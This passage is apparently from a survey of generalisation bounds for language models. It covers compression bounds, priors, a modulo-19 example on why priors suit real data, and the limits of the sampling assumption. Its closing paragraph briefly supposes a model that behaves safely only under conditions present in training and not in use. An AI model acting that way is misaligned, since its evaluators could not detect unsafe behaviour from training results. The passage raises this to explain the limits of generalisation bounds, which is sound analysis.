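The token bound covers less than the document bound. It limits the average loss on newly drawn next tokens for the contexts in the training data, but not the loss on new contexts. Lotfi and colleagues argue that low loss still requires generalisation because many different tokens can follow most contexts. They also estimated the quantity they bound for GPT-2 models of different sizes and found correlations of 97.9% with accuracy on other tasks and 99.1% with perplexity, a standard transform of log loss. This evidence is limited because GPT-2 comes in only four sizes.

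*Requential Coding* (2026) has since improved the bounds by compressing models better, using self-generated training data. For models trained once on 2 billion tokens, its bounds improve with model size, as the test loss does. Even under idealised assumptions, bounds from rounded weights are competitive only for small models trained on unusually large amounts of data. When the smallest models are excluded, the code length per parameter falls as a power law in model size. If this trend continues and the data grow in proportion to the model, the certified gap will shrink towards zero.

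Priors learned from the training data are used less here, probably for several reasons. A partly trained checkpoint could serve as a prior for the remaining tokens, but when a model sees each token only once, its loss on the next batch is already a test on fresh data. With a million held-out documents, the allowance for sampling error is about 0.02 bits, far below any penalty in the table. Private training, the other way to learn a prior, would require adding strong noise to billions of weights. These papers also aim to explain generalisation by compressibility, and a learned prior would leave most of what the model has learned unexplained.

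The prior depends on data when a bound covers only a later stage of training. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) studies training on tasks whose answers a program can check. Its prior gives more probability to models that differ from the pre-trained checkpoint by a short update, so the weights learned in pre-training carry no penalty. As with a split sample, the guarantee requires the tasks to be independent of the pre-training data, so it would fail if the same tasks had appeared in that data.

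*Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) uses more informative priors over prompts, which are often chosen using few examples. With a vocabulary of 50,000, a uniform prior gives a 20-token prompt a penalty of 216 nats, which makes the bound vacuous for 100 examples. A prior that gave each token a probability of 5% would reduce the penalty to 60 nats and the margin to 56 percentage points.

*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) covers models that grade text. It combines compression with a Catoni-type bound that lets β be chosen after training without a union bound, and finds that this combination gives the tightest bound for its setting.

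### Why does one prior suit real data?

The bound can be small for a compressible model, but Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) argue in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* that it cannot explain why real data suit a prior that favours such models. Applying the same invertible transformation to the prior and the posterior leaves the KL divergence unchanged, so the linear bound allows the same generalisation gap before and after.

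One of their examples makes this concrete. An unknown function maps the numbers 0 to 18 to themselves, with arithmetic modulo 19, and we observe f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. Two candidates fit:

f₁(x) = x,  f₂(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11).

The candidates f₁ and f₂ predict f(0) = 0 and f(0) = 9. There are 361 linear functions, so a uniform prior over them gives f₁ a penalty of ln 361, or 5.9 nats. Adding x³ − 4x² to each one produces another 361 functions, which include f₂, and a uniform prior over this second set gives f₂ the same penalty. Both candidates also have zero training loss, so their bounds are identical. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer f₁, although most people would.

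The argument is correct about the divergence, but it does not make all priors equally good for a given data set. The bound on the true risk also contains the training loss, which the transformation can change. Since f₁ and f₂ agree only at 4, 8 and 11, at least one of them would be wrong on any other input. In the two-level example, a transformation that scrambled the answers of every good predictor could also raise the free energy from 0.01 to about 0.5. In the binary-kl bound, even the limit on the gap depends on the training loss.

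The data can show that one prior fits better than another, and the certificates remain valid. But the bound gives no reason to have expected the better prior to work before seeing data. Compressibility alone does not provide one, because every prior favours short descriptions in some language. Ebtekar and colleagues propose an ideal predictor that favours programs that are short given all the information the learner already has. They prove that another predictor can do substantially better only if its code contains additional information about the data. The ideal predictor is not computable, and the result applies to log loss, not to error rates. The result also does not show that the world has to be predictable.

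### What the sampling assumption excludes

Apart from the token-level bounds, the guarantees here assume that training examples are drawn independently from the same distribution D as future ones. Near-duplicates violate independence. Suppose the 60,000 images in the MNIST-sized example were ten copies each of 6,000 independent images. The correct n would be 6,000, and the bound would rise from 9.9% to 45%.

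Whether examples are independent depends on how one draws them, not on how similar they look. Lotfi and colleagues point out that cutting a text collection into sequences and drawing from them independently gives a valid bound. The bound then covers only sequences from that fixed collection, not new text from the same source.

A shift in the data distribution between training and use changes the true risk. If a classifier has a certified error of 2% under D, but 10% of the inputs in use come from another distribution, its error can be as high as 11.8%. The classifier could also fail on every input of a kind that makes up 1% of D and still meet the certificate. If it does, and half of the inputs in use are of that kind, its error is at least 50%.

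Ebtekar and colleagues mention image classifiers that distinguish water birds from land birds by the water in the background. Such a classifier can have low true risk if new photographs show the same pattern, but it fails on a water bird photographed on land. They describe a similar problem in AI safety, where a model might behave safely only under a condition that holds throughout training but not in use. This model has the same training loss as one that always behaves safely, and the same true risk under the training distribution.
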